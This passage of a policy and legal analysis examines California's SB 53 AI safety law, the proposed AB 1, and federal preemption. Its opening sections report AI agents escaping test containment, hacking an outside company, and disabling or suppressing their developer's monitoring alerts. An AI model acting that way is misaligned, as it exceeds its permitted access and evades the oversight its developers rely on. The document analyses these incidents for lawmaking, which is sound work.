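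Problems with SB 53's definition of critical safety incident emerged within seven months of the law taking effect. The Governor and legislators responded before CDT's first report was due, with a bill that would also rewrite definitions CDT was still reviewing.

### Why the OpenAI hack fell below the reporting threshold

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its AI agents had escaped from a supposedly isolated testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The agent acted on its own. State officials said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, and the law's four kinds of critical safety incident explain why.

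| Kind of incident | What the hack involved | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a model's weights | Unauthorized access to another company's servers | Death or injury resulting from access to a frontier model's weights |
| Catastrophic risk materializes | A cyberattack without human direction, by a model outside its developer's control | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage |
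| Loss of control | A model outside its developer's control | Death or injury |
| Deception of the developer | Escape from a testing environment | Clear evidence that the model deceived OpenAI |

The hack fits the third kind almost exactly, except that Boone doesn't mention anyone getting hurt. If an agent had escaped the same way and injured one person, the incident would have been reportable.

The fourth kind is harder to rule out because it doesn't require any harm. OpenAI could not rely on the agent being in a test, because SB 53 excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception against the developer's controls. An agent that hacks an outside company also arguably demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. The main doubt is whether it used "deceptive techniques" against OpenAI. A model can break through a barrier without misleading anyone, and SB 53 doesn't say whether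 that is enough.

The state's conclusion is therefore reasonable but not certain. *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's page introducing her bill to strengthen SB 53, says it is "unclear" whether any incident in the past year met the threshold.

A later disclosure by OpenAI looks closer to the fourth kind. According to the Attorney General's lawsuit, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it had deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If agents did this during ordinary work, the exclusion for evaluations would not apply. OpenAI could still argue that switching off a monitor isn't deception, or that the episode didn't demonstrate enough additional risk. The public can't tell whether OpenAI filed a report, because incident reports are confidential.

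### What the state missed

The Hugging Face hack may have been one of many incidents that fell below the threshold. California alleges that OpenAI's experimental agents escaped containment more than 80 times (Katz, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*). If none of these escapes injured anyone or met the test for deception, the reporting rule would not have required OpenAI to tell OES about any of them.

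A report would have given the state information early. OES could have shared it with other officials, though the California Legislature requires it to first strongly consider any risks to trade secrets and security. Without a clear duty to report, the state depended on what OpenAI chose to disclose and what its own investigators could find. According to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), the lawsuit also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling those investigations.

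Bonta filed the suit on November 16, almost four months after OpenAI's announcement. He argues that the company is a public nuisance under state law, and wants a judge to make it change its practices and give up profits from the allegedly risky conduct. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the hack. Even a successful lawsuit takes much longer than the 15 days allowed for a report.

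The European Union has a similar problem despite its lower compute threshold. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains that the EU's duty to report serious incidents also depends on one definition. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software, and hasn't said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI suggests uncertainty about the duty's scope may be partly responsible. Lowering California's compute threshold would likewise not make an incident reportable if the developer was already covered.

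### Newsom's order and the November report

Governor Newsom set out to amend SB 53 through Executive Order N-9-26, signed on September 18. The order gave the Government Operations Agency 59 days to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws, in consultation with OES and national experts. Pho reports that Wiener, however, thinks the mistake was to replace his vetoed bill, SB 1047, with a narrower law.

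The order called for advice on widening the definition of critical safety incident to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those that large frontier developers had recently reported. It also called for advice on placing independent auditors inside large developers' laboratories, having outsiders verify companies' safety documents, and requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models. It did not specifically request advice on the compute threshold or the revenue limit.

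Widening the definition is difficult because SB 53 doesn't define "loss of control", so the requirement of death or injury currently separates serious incidents from trivial ones. If legislators deleted that requirement, a company might have to report an agent that opened the wrong file. Legislators could limit the reporting duty to agents that enter another organization's systems, which would cover the Hugging Face hack but not agents that disable their own developer's monitoring. They could also cover any unauthorized action that defeats a developer's security controls, which would include both cases, but a company would need to decide what counted as a control.

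The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned about this kind of difficulty in comments on a proposed federal framework that also uses the term "critical safety incident". It pointed out that four years after Congress passed CIRCIA, the federal cyber-incident law, a reportable incident still had no settled definition. Without one, it argued, officials can't enforce the duty to report.

The order's focus on recent incidents could leave other gaps. The theft of a model's weights, for instance, is not a loss of control in the sense of a model acting on its own. If legislators add only events like those of 2026, they may have to amend the definition again after a theft.

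Meanwhile, legislators questioned AI company executives and experts at a committee hearing in October, according to Leathley's *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (2026).

The Government Operations Agency's report, released on November 18, recommended expanding incident reporting, along with measures that went well beyond definitions. A summary by the Governor of California lists independent testing throughout a model's training and use, and a power to cap *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Johnson (2026) explains in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* that the state could order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong.

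According to the summary, the state should set baseline standards for "all AI companies". If that phrase is taken literally, the standards would apply whether or not a company had trained a frontier model, so the definitions that CDT reviews would matter less. Those definitions remained central to the bill that followed.

### What AB 1 would change

Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act, on December 7, 2026. The bill would change both the definitions in CDT's review and those outside it.

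| Subject | SB 53 | AB 1 as introduced | In CDT's review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 training operations | Threshold of 10^25 | Yes |
| Large frontier developer | More than $500 million in revenue last year, with affiliates | More than $100 million a year spent on frontier AI research and development | Yes |
| Critical safety incident | Four kinds, three of which require actual harm | Also covers loss-of-control incidents like those of summer 2026 | No |
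| Catastrophic risk | Mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage, by one of three routes | Also covers recursive self-improvement | No |
| Ordinary incident report | Within 15 days | Within 24 hours | No |
| Warning of imminent danger to life | Within 24 hours | Within one hour | No |

The compute threshold and the treatment of recursive self-improvement come from Mowshowitz's analysis of the bill, and the rest of the AB 1 column comes from Bauer-Kahan's summary.

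AB 1's two coverage changes would affect companies differently. SB 53 doesn't currently cover a start-up that trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations and spends $40 million a year on research. Under AB 1, that start-up would be a frontier developer and would have to report critical safety incidents, but it would avoid the heaviest duties. A laboratory with $30 million in revenue and $400 million in research spending would become a large frontier developer if it had trained a frontier model.

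The spending test could also remove some companies from the definition of a large frontier developer. If the test replaced the revenue limit entirely and the retailer in the earlier example spent $50 million on its one frontier model, the retailer would no longer qualify. At the chip prices assumed earlier, a training run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million, so a company could train several such models a year and stay below $100 million.

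AB 1 would also require developers to assess frontier models for catastrophic risk before using them internally and before releasing them. The state would assign evaluators to work inside large frontier developers. Washenko (2026) notes in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* that the bill would extend the state's rules to model development.

#### The federal option and the yearly review

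Bauer-Kahan's summary mentions no change to the federal option for incident reporting or to CDT's yearly review. Even if AB 1 leaves the wording of both unchanged, it would change how they work.

Under AB 1, OES would have to compare federal standards with a stricter California rule. CIRCIA's 72-hour deadline, for example, would be longer than AB 1's 24-hour deadline. The October guidance from NIST, CISA and the NSA would fit AB 1's wider definition of an incident better than it fits SB 53's. But the guidance has no binding deadline, which would matter more under AB 1, and it would probably remain ineligible.

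AB 1 could also reduce what California loses by accepting federal reports. The bill would let OES issue emergency orders to contain a critical safety incident or to disclose information about one. If this power applied to companies that had opted in to a federal standard, OES could demand details they had sent only to a federal agency, but it would first need to know that an incident had happened.

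CDT would still review the same three definitions, but it would start from new numbers. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that the legislative session begins in earnest on January 4, 2027. If CDT files its first report on time, legislators will have its advice just as they start work on AB 1 and could use it to evaluate the 10^25 threshold.

### AB 1's prospects and the objections to it

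Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas is a co-author of AB 1, and Bonta and the California Department of Justice sponsor it alongside two advocacy groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to move quickly on AI safety legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Several employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have praised the bill, speaking for themselves rather than their companies.

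AB 1 will have to compete for attention. Legislators introduced more than a dozen AI bills on the first day of the session, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026). One of them, SB 27, would limit how much computing power companies can use for recursive self-improvement. It is more aggressive than AB 1 and may draw much of the opposition.

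If AB 1 passes as an ordinary bill in 2027, it will take effect on January 1, 2028, more than 17 months after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face hack. That is close to the 18-month delay estimated earlier for turning CDT's evidence into a new threshold. The crisis made legislators act sooner, but their bill still has to follow the usual calendar. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) lists a budget bill and emergency powers as possible faster routes, besides an urgency clause.

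Mowshowitz strongly supports AB 1 but says it has technical issues that legislators need to fix. He also expects critics to call it regulatory capture, meaning that rules for advanced AI would end up protecting the leading companies from competition. He answers that the bill's meaningful restrictions fall on those companies themselves. This is persuasive for the embedded evaluators, which only large frontier developers would have to accept, but less so for the lower compute threshold, which would bring smaller competitors under the reporting rules.

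The trade groups' objection to the 15-day deadline applies more strongly to a 24-hour deadline. A company with one day to report will know much less, particularly if it must first decide whether an agent's odd behavior counts as a loss of control. Allowing a short initial notice, followed by an amended report, would solve most of this problem.

A broad definition could also produce more reports than OES can handle. If all the alleged escapes had been reportable, a single company would have filed 80 or more reports, many of them perhaps about minor events. But Ziosi and colleagues say the state must also make sure it hears enough about serious incidents, and after 2026, hearing too little is the more pressing problem.

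### Whether the yearly review is still needed

Four and a half months passed between OpenAI's announcement and the introduction of AB 1. In that time, the Governor commissioned expert advice, an agency delivered it, and legislators proposed new versions of two of the definitions CDT was reviewing. CDT did not appear to have filed anything. The review might therefore seem redundant, since politicians would update the law when they see a good reason to and ignore CDT when they don't.

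The events of 2026 are weaker evidence for this conclusion than they seem. CDT could not have fixed the incident definition, because the Legislature left that term out of the yearly review. AB 1 would lower the compute threshold, but the Hugging Face hack is little evidence of where that threshold should be. State officials said the hack fell below the reporting threshold, not that OpenAI's model was too small for the law to cover.

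An outdated compute threshold is also much less likely to cause a public scandal. If a capable model takes only 8 × 10^25 operations to train, its developer may publish no transparency report and file no incident reports, without breaking the law or announcing anything unusual. A crisis might eventually expose the gap, but only after the model had caused trouble. Officials can use a scheduled review to look for such models earlier.

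The political conditions of 2026 were also unusual. Agents had attacked governments, banks and private companies, and Newsom, whom many expect to run for president, was presenting California as an alternative to federal inaction. In a quieter year, a bill to change the threshold would have less public pressure behind it, and a report from CDT could supply some of the evidence.

Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy. Much of the evidence behind AB 1 came from companies' voluntary disclosures, so AB 1 is a weaker example of this than it might appear. OES's annual account of incidents will not end the reliance on voluntary disclosure. Developers may never tell OES about events they have no duty to report, so the account could list few incidents because the definition was too narrow.

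The review would be more useful if it also covered "critical safety incident" and "catastrophic risk". OES could assess both terms better than CDT because it receives the incident reports and the internal-use summaries. It could compare the reports with incidents that companies, journalists or foreign regulators had disclosed, and tell the Legislature which of those incidents the definitions didn't cover. AB 1 could add this duty, but Bauer-Kahan's summary doesn't mention it.

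## How federal preemption differs from California's voluntary deference

California can strengthen SB 53, narrow it, or let companies follow a federal rule instead, unless federal law prevents it. Under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. This is called *preemption*, and it does not require the state's consent. As of early December 2026, no federal statute or court ruling appears to have preempted any part of SB 53.

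### Three kinds of preemption

In *express preemption*, Congress passes a statute that explicitly bars states from regulating something. If Congress barred states from requiring AI developers to publish safety frameworks, California could no longer enforce that duty. Courts would still have to interpret the ban. A ban on framework requirements alone would leave incident reporting in place, and probably the rule against misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

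In *field preemption*, Congress regulates a subject so thoroughly that it leaves no room for state law. For example, in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court treated the safety of nuclear plants as a federal matter but let California block new plants for economic reasons. If Congress created a regulator that licensed every frontier training run and supervised its safety, a court might hold that SB 53 is preempted, even if it contradicted no federal rule. California could hardly claim an economic purpose, because the act is about safety.

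*Conflict preemption* takes two forms. In one, a company cannot obey both the federal and the state law. For example, a federal regulation might forbid companies to disclose anything about a cyberattack during an FBI investigation, while SB 53 gives them 15 days to describe it to OES. In the other, the state law is an obstacle to what Congress wanted to achieve. If Congress encouraged candid reports by promising to keep them inside one federal agency, a company could argue that California undermines this promise by demanding the same facts.

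A state rule can be stricter than federal law without conflicting with it. In *Florida Lime & Avocado Growers v. Paul* (1963), the Supreme Court let California exclude avocados that federal rules treated as mature, because growers could satisfy both sets of rules. Likewise, a developer that must report to a federal agency within 30 days and to OES within 15 days can meet both deadlines.

### What California controls when it defers

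The federal option in section 22757.13 also lets a company follow a federal rule instead of a state one, but California sets the terms.

| | Deference under SB 53 | Preemption |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | OES designates a standard, and each developer chooses whether to use it | Congress, or an agency acting under power from Congress |
| Duties affected | Incident reporting only | Any duty |
| Strength of the federal rule | Substantially equivalent or stricter | Can be weaker, or no rule at all |
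| How it ends | OES revokes the designation, the developer withdraws, or the Legislature repeals the option | Congress or the agency changes federal law, or a court finds no preemption |

If a federal agency gave developers 60 days to report incidents, OES could not designate that rule because it would be weaker than California's 15-day deadline, so the state deadline would still apply. But if the federal rule were a valid *ceiling*, which forbids states to demand more, it would override California's deadline. A *floor* would not, because it lets states demand more.

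### What section 5 of the act adds

Section 5 of the act sets out how SB 53 fits with other laws.

#### The preemption sentence

Under section 5(e), the act does not apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law". The Supremacy Clause would produce the same result without this sentence, which also does not make preemption easier to prove, since a court must first find that federal law displaces the state rule.

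Section 5(e) might, however, matter to OES. The California Constitution bars a state agency from refusing to enforce a statute on the ground that federal law forbids it, unless an appellate court has already ruled that it does. OES might therefore have to keep enforcing the reporting rules while a preemption case is pending. It could cite section 5(e) to argue that it is not refusing to enforce the act, because the act does not apply. A court might reject this argument, since OES would still be deciding for itself that federal law had displaced the rules.

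#### Federal contracts

SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal entity and a frontier developer. This exception adds more than the preemption sentence does, because a contract term ordinarily cannot override a state statute.

Suppose the Defense Department hires a developer to run a model on a classified network, and the contract forbids disclosing failures to outsiders. If the developer loses control of the model and someone is injured, the developer cannot report the incident to OES without breaking the contract, so SB 53 does not require the report. The developer must still publish its framework because the contract does not prevent that. If the contract forbids only naming the military unit involved, the developer can file the report without the name.

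The contract exception could become a loophole. SB 53 does not require a contract's secrecy terms to be reasonable, so a federal agency that disliked the act could offer developers broad terms without asking Congress. Each developer would have to agree to the terms, but some might welcome them.

#### Invalid provisions and other laws

If a court strikes down one provision, the rest of the act stays in force wherever it can work alone. Incident reporting could continue without the safety frameworks. Large developers' transparency reports would lose some of their content, because they summarize assessments made under those frameworks. Without the definition of "frontier model", almost nothing in the act could be enforced.

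The act also leaves duties and remedies under other laws in place, so complying with it would not by itself protect OpenAI from the California Department of Justice's lawsuit.

In AGORA's copy of the act, Section 5 itself preempts city and county rules adopted since January 1, 2025, that specifically regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, therefore cannot adopt stricter rules of this kind.

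### Whether the federal option protects SB 53

California could argue that SB 53 doesn't interfere with federal policy because it already lets companies follow federal rules. The argument has some force for incident reporting. If OES designated a federal standard, a developer could avoid reporting the same incident twice, which would make it harder to call California's rules an obstacle to the federal system. The designation could also avoid a direct conflict, because if federal law let developers report only to a federal agency, those that had opted into the federal standard could do so without breaking SB 53.

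This defense depends on a designation that OES has not made. It also fails where California would need it most, because a federal government that wanted lighter regulation would probably write a rule weaker than California's, and OES could not designate such a rule.

The option to follow a federal standard would not protect SB 53 from an express ban, because Congress can forbid even a state rule that defers to federal standards. The option also would not help if Congress occupied the whole field. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that made it a state crime to break federal rules on registering immigrants, because Congress had left no room even for state rules that matched its own. Similarly, a developer that opts in to a federal standard under SB 53 and then fails to meet it violates state law. That part of the option could also be preempted if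 Congress occupied the field of frontier AI safety.

The option also does not protect the duties to publish frameworks and to assess and disclose catastrophic risk. A different provision protects those duties slightly by letting developers redact published documents to comply with federal law. If a federal rule made certain test results secret, a company could remove them and publish the rest.

### The executive order and what followed

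On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In it, he called for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and told four parts of the government to act against state AI laws in the meantime.

| Body | What Trump ordered | Deadline | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws | January 10, 2026 | The department joined a suit against Colorado in April |
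| Commerce Department | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | March 11 | Missed the deadline; later status unclear |
| Commerce Department | Deny certain broadband funds to states on the list | March 11 | Missed the deadline; no confirmed AI condition |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models | 90 days after the list | No confirmed proceeding |
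| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when its ban on deception overrides state AI laws | March 11 | Published a proposal on July 1 |

#### The Justice Department and the courts

Nobody appears to have challenged SB 53 in court. On April 9, Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado over its law against algorithmic discrimination, the only state AI law that Trump named in the order. The Justice Department then joined the case, in what seems to have been its first attempt since the order to have a state AI law struck down, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026). Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported that the department did not immediately say whether the suit was part of the Task Force's work.

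The Justice Department alleged that Colorado violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups such as races and sexes. That argument would not apply to SB 53, which has no such rule.

The case did show that a lawsuit can affect a state law before any court rules on it. Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court decided whether to block it, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. In May, before any ruling, the state replaced the law with a narrower one, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) recounts. California could face similar pressure to weaken SB 53 even if it had a good chance of winning in court.

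#### Commerce, the FCC and federal money

Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported on April 24 that the Commerce Department had neither completed nor announced its list, though some online guides say the department published it on March 11 and named SB 53. The delay also held up the FCC, whose 90 days begin only when Commerce publishes the list.

Trump wanted states on the list to lose access to non-deployment funds from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, the money left over after planned broadband construction. At the end of June, about $20 billion was still on hold, and the official in charge promised guidance that summer (Roll Call, *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold*, 2026). In September, the program's managers directed some of the money to homes and businesses that still lacked service and said more guidance would not come soon (Neenan,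 *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*, 2026).

A funding condition differs from preemption because a state can keep its law by giving up the money, though that can be a hard choice. The Trump administration offered California a $1.42 billion broadband grant on condition that it stop enforcing its broadband rules, including net neutrality, for 14 years (Dayen, 2026, *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections*). That condition doesn't cover SB 53, but Trump also told agencies to consider making other grants depend on a state's promise not to enforce its AI laws.

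California could challenge such a condition. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court said that conditions on federal money should be clear and related to the spending's purpose. The link between broadband and AI incident reporting is weak. Trump seems to have anticipated this objection, because he told Commerce to explain how differing state AI laws threaten broadband projects.

#### The FTC's proposal

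The FTC's proposed policy statement concerns companies that make their models' answers less accurate, including in response to state law, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026). The FTC argued that its ban on deceptive practices could override laws like Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. The FTC proposed the statement by a vote of 2 to 0 and took comments until July 31 (FTC, 2026). The proposal was still not final in late November.

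Even if the FTC is right, its theory does not apply to SB 53, which does not require models to give false answers and forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A policy statement is also normally the least binding form of agency guidance, as the law firm BCLP notes in its guide *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026).

### Why an executive order alone is not enough

The Supremacy Clause gives the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties priority over state law. Agency regulations can also preempt state law, but only if Congress has given the agency the necessary power. An executive order mainly directs the federal government's own staff. It can have the force of law when it rests on a power given to the President by Congress or the Constitution, but Trump's order cites no statute that lets him cancel state AI laws.

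The Supreme Court enforced this limit in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), holding that a memorandum from President George W. Bush could not make Texas courts set aside their own procedural rules. Trump's order fits the same view of presidential power. In it, he asked his advisers to draft legislation that would preempt state laws, and said his administration would act against the most onerous ones until a national standard existed.

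Presidents have more power in foreign affairs. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that made insurers disclose policies sold in Europe around the time of the Holocaust, because the law interfered with agreements the President had made with foreign governments. If a President made an international agreement on AI safety, the federal government could argue that SB 53's disclosures interfered with it. That argument might not succeed, because the Court in *Medellín* treated agreements settling claims between nations as a narrow category.

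### The strongest arguments against SB 53

Trump told the Task Force to consider several legal grounds, including interstate commerce and existing federal regulations. LawAI points out that the Task Force may also use any other ground the Justice Department can find.

#### Interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states. Courts infer from this power that states may not discriminate against that commerce or burden it excessively, even if Congress has passed no law on the subject. This rule is called the *dormant commerce clause*.

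The federal government could argue that California is setting AI safety rules for the whole country. A Texas company's framework has to cover training and internal use in Texas, and SB 53's definition of a frontier developer does not require any connection to California.

California has a strong reply in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). The Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. The Court refused to invalidate a state law merely because it has large effects elsewhere. SB 53 also applies the same rules to companies inside and outside California. Its paperwork is a small burden for a company with over $500 million in revenue, while an AI catastrophe could harm Californians wherever the developer trained the model.

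The government could answer that the pork law covered only meat sold in California, but SB 53 also covers models that companies use internally and never sell. A court could reduce this problem by reading SB 53 to require some link to California, because the state's courts generally presume that a statute does not cover conduct entirely outside its borders. SB 53 would probably survive, though a court might not allow the state to apply it to a company with little presence in California.

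#### Compelled speech

The First Amendment is probably a greater threat to SB 53's publication duties. Trump told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that may unconstitutionally force AI developers to disclose information. Companies have won similar arguments in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the court found that X would probably succeed in challenging a duty to report how it defined and handled content such as hate speech. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), it continued to block a California rule that required online businesses to assess whether their products could expose children to harmful content. SB 53 similarly requires large frontier developers to publish their views on risk.

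But those cases concerned opinions about lawful speech, while SB 53 concerns the physical and financial dangers of a product. Courts also give states more room to require factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial settings. A model's release date is clearly factual, but a summary of its catastrophic risks combines facts with judgment, so it is easier to challenge. The requirement to file confidential incident reports is the least vulnerable to challenge because the reports describe specific events to a regulator.

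If a company won on this ground, the court would be applying the Constitution directly rather than finding preemption, and OES could not solve the problem by designating a federal standard.

#### Existing federal rules

The claim that current federal regulations preempt SB 53 is much weaker. No binding federal regulation covers the four kinds of critical safety incident. The federal government could argue that its policy is to regulate AI lightly, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Puerto Rico Department of Consumer Affairs v. Isla Petroleum* (1988). A federal decision not to regulate does not stop states from regulating unless federal law also takes that power away.

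### If an agency issued a disclosure standard

The standard that Trump asked the FCC to consider could preempt parts of SB 53, or OES could designate it as an alternative to California's reporting rules. The FCC would need authority over AI models to preempt state law, but Congress created the agency to regulate communications such as telephone service and broadcasting.

In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court rejected the FCC's blanket ban on state net neutrality rules because the agency had given up its own authority to impose such rules. The Ninth Circuit relied on similar reasoning in *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022) when it let California enforce its net neutrality law. California could likewise argue that an agency with no power to regulate AI developers has no power to stop a state from doing so.

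If the FCC or another agency did have the authority, the outcome would depend on what the standard required and whether it let states set stricter rules.

| Federal standard | Would it preempt SB 53? | Could OES designate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Floor: incident reports within 10 days | No | Yes, if it covers equivalent events and targets catastrophic risk |
| Ceiling: incident reports within 10 days | Yes, for incident reporting | Perhaps, but there would be no state reporting rule left to replace |
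| Ceiling: incident reports within 60 days | Yes, for incident reporting | No, it is too weak |
| Ceiling: publication of basic facts about each model | Yes, for transparency reports and perhaps frameworks | No, it has no incident reporting |

OES can also designate voluntary guidance, so an agency without the authority to preempt SB 53 could still write a standard that California accepts.

A "minimally burdensome" standard is more likely to resemble the 60-day ceiling than the 10-day floor. If the FCC opened a proceeding, California could argue for a floor in public comments and explain what OES would need in order to designate the standard.

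## What the federal bills would do to each part of SB 53

As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law preempting SB 53, but members had proposed several with very different effects. A 2025 proposal would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws and created no federal rules. The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act would replace much of SB 53 with similar federal duties. A House plan announced in November would create federal duties and let states keep stronger laws.

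SB 53's federal option would be most useful under the November plan, because without the option companies would have to report the same incident to both governments. If Congress abolished California's incident reports, there would be no state reports for the option to replace.

### The 2025 moratorium

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models" for ten years. The ban would also have applied to cities and counties, according to R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (2025). It created no federal duty to publish safety frameworks, assess catastrophic risk or report incidents.

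SB 53 was still a bill at the time. If Congress had enacted the ban that July, California could have passed SB 53 but could not have enforced it until July 2035.

The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1 on July 1, 2025. The vote makes opposition to preemption look stronger than it was. The Center for American Progress (2025) attributed the defeat to how lawmakers had written the ban to satisfy the special rules for budget bills. Senator Ted Cruz promised to bring it back and included it in an AI policy framework he released in September 2025.

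### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that combined a temporary ban on state laws with new federal duties. They wanted comments before introducing a bill, according to *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Two more members from each party joined them.

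Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still enforce general laws and regulate how people use or deploy AI. The preemption would expire three years after enactment.

*Frequently Asked Questions, Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, lists SB 53 among the state laws that the draft would "federalize". Roll Call noted that the draft itself does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. The law firm DLA Piper likewise concluded in its guide, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), that the draft could preempt the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois.

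California might be able to save SB 53's transparency report requirement by arguing that it regulates deployment, since a developer has to publish a report only when it deploys a model. That argument would not work for the summaries of risks from internal use. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* identifies the line between development and deployment as one of the draft's open questions.

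#### Federal duties and audits

Many of the federal duties would be familiar to companies that already follow SB 53. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish and follow a safety framework. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents to CAISI within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone was in imminent danger. The summary lists "frontier model" as a defined term but gives no compute threshold.

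Unlike SB 53, which requires no audit, the draft would require every large frontier developer to hire an *independent verification organization*, a private auditor licensed by CAISI. The auditor would check whether the company was following its framework and whether the framework was good enough.

The draft's incident-reporting duty would probably pass California's equivalence test, provided its definition of a critical safety incident covers the same four kinds of event. The deadlines are the same, and the rules address catastrophic risk. But for the first three years, the federal report would probably have no enforceable state duty to replace.

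That could change when the ban expired. The summary applies the three-year limit only to preemption, so the federal duties would continue. California could start enforcing SB 53 again, and OES could designate the federal reporting rule so companies wouldn't have to report twice. CDT's yearly reports would help the Legislature update the definitions before the ban expired.

In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but "net-negative as written" because it would preempt so many state laws.

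### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte, Trahan and the same four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. The House referred it to two committees that day, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no later action. The bill's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), shares much of its language with SB 53 but differs in several important ways.

| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
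|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 training operations | More than 10^26 training operations |
| Large frontier developer | More than $500 million in revenue last year, with affiliates | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months, with affiliates |
| Theft of a model's weights | Reportable if it causes death or injury | Reportable even if nobody is hurt |
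| Loss of control | Reportable if it causes death or injury | Reportable even if nobody is hurt |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe an incident occurred |
| Warning of imminent danger to life | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Who receives ordinary reports | OES | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and state attorneys general who opt in |
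| Maximum civil penalty for not reporting | $1 million per violation, for large frontier developers only | $1 million per violation per day, for any frontier developer |

The FRONTIER Act's reporting duty would very probably pass California's equivalence test. It covers all four kinds of critical safety incident, applies to every frontier developer and has a shorter deadline than SB 53. OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face would probably have been reportable as a loss of control, though neither the FRONTIER Act nor SB 53 defines that term.

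The spending test would also cover some companies earlier. The laboratory in the earlier example has $60 million in revenue in 2026, and its revenue triples every year. If it had spent $1 billion on AI over the preceding three years, it would be a large frontier developer under the federal bill two years before it became one under SB 53. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no revenue would still avoid the heavier duties under both the bill and SB 53.

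The bill would require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months would fall into a higher tier. They would have to hire a licensed auditor to judge whether their safety measures were adequate and report at least every six months.

#### Whether SB 53's duties are "new"

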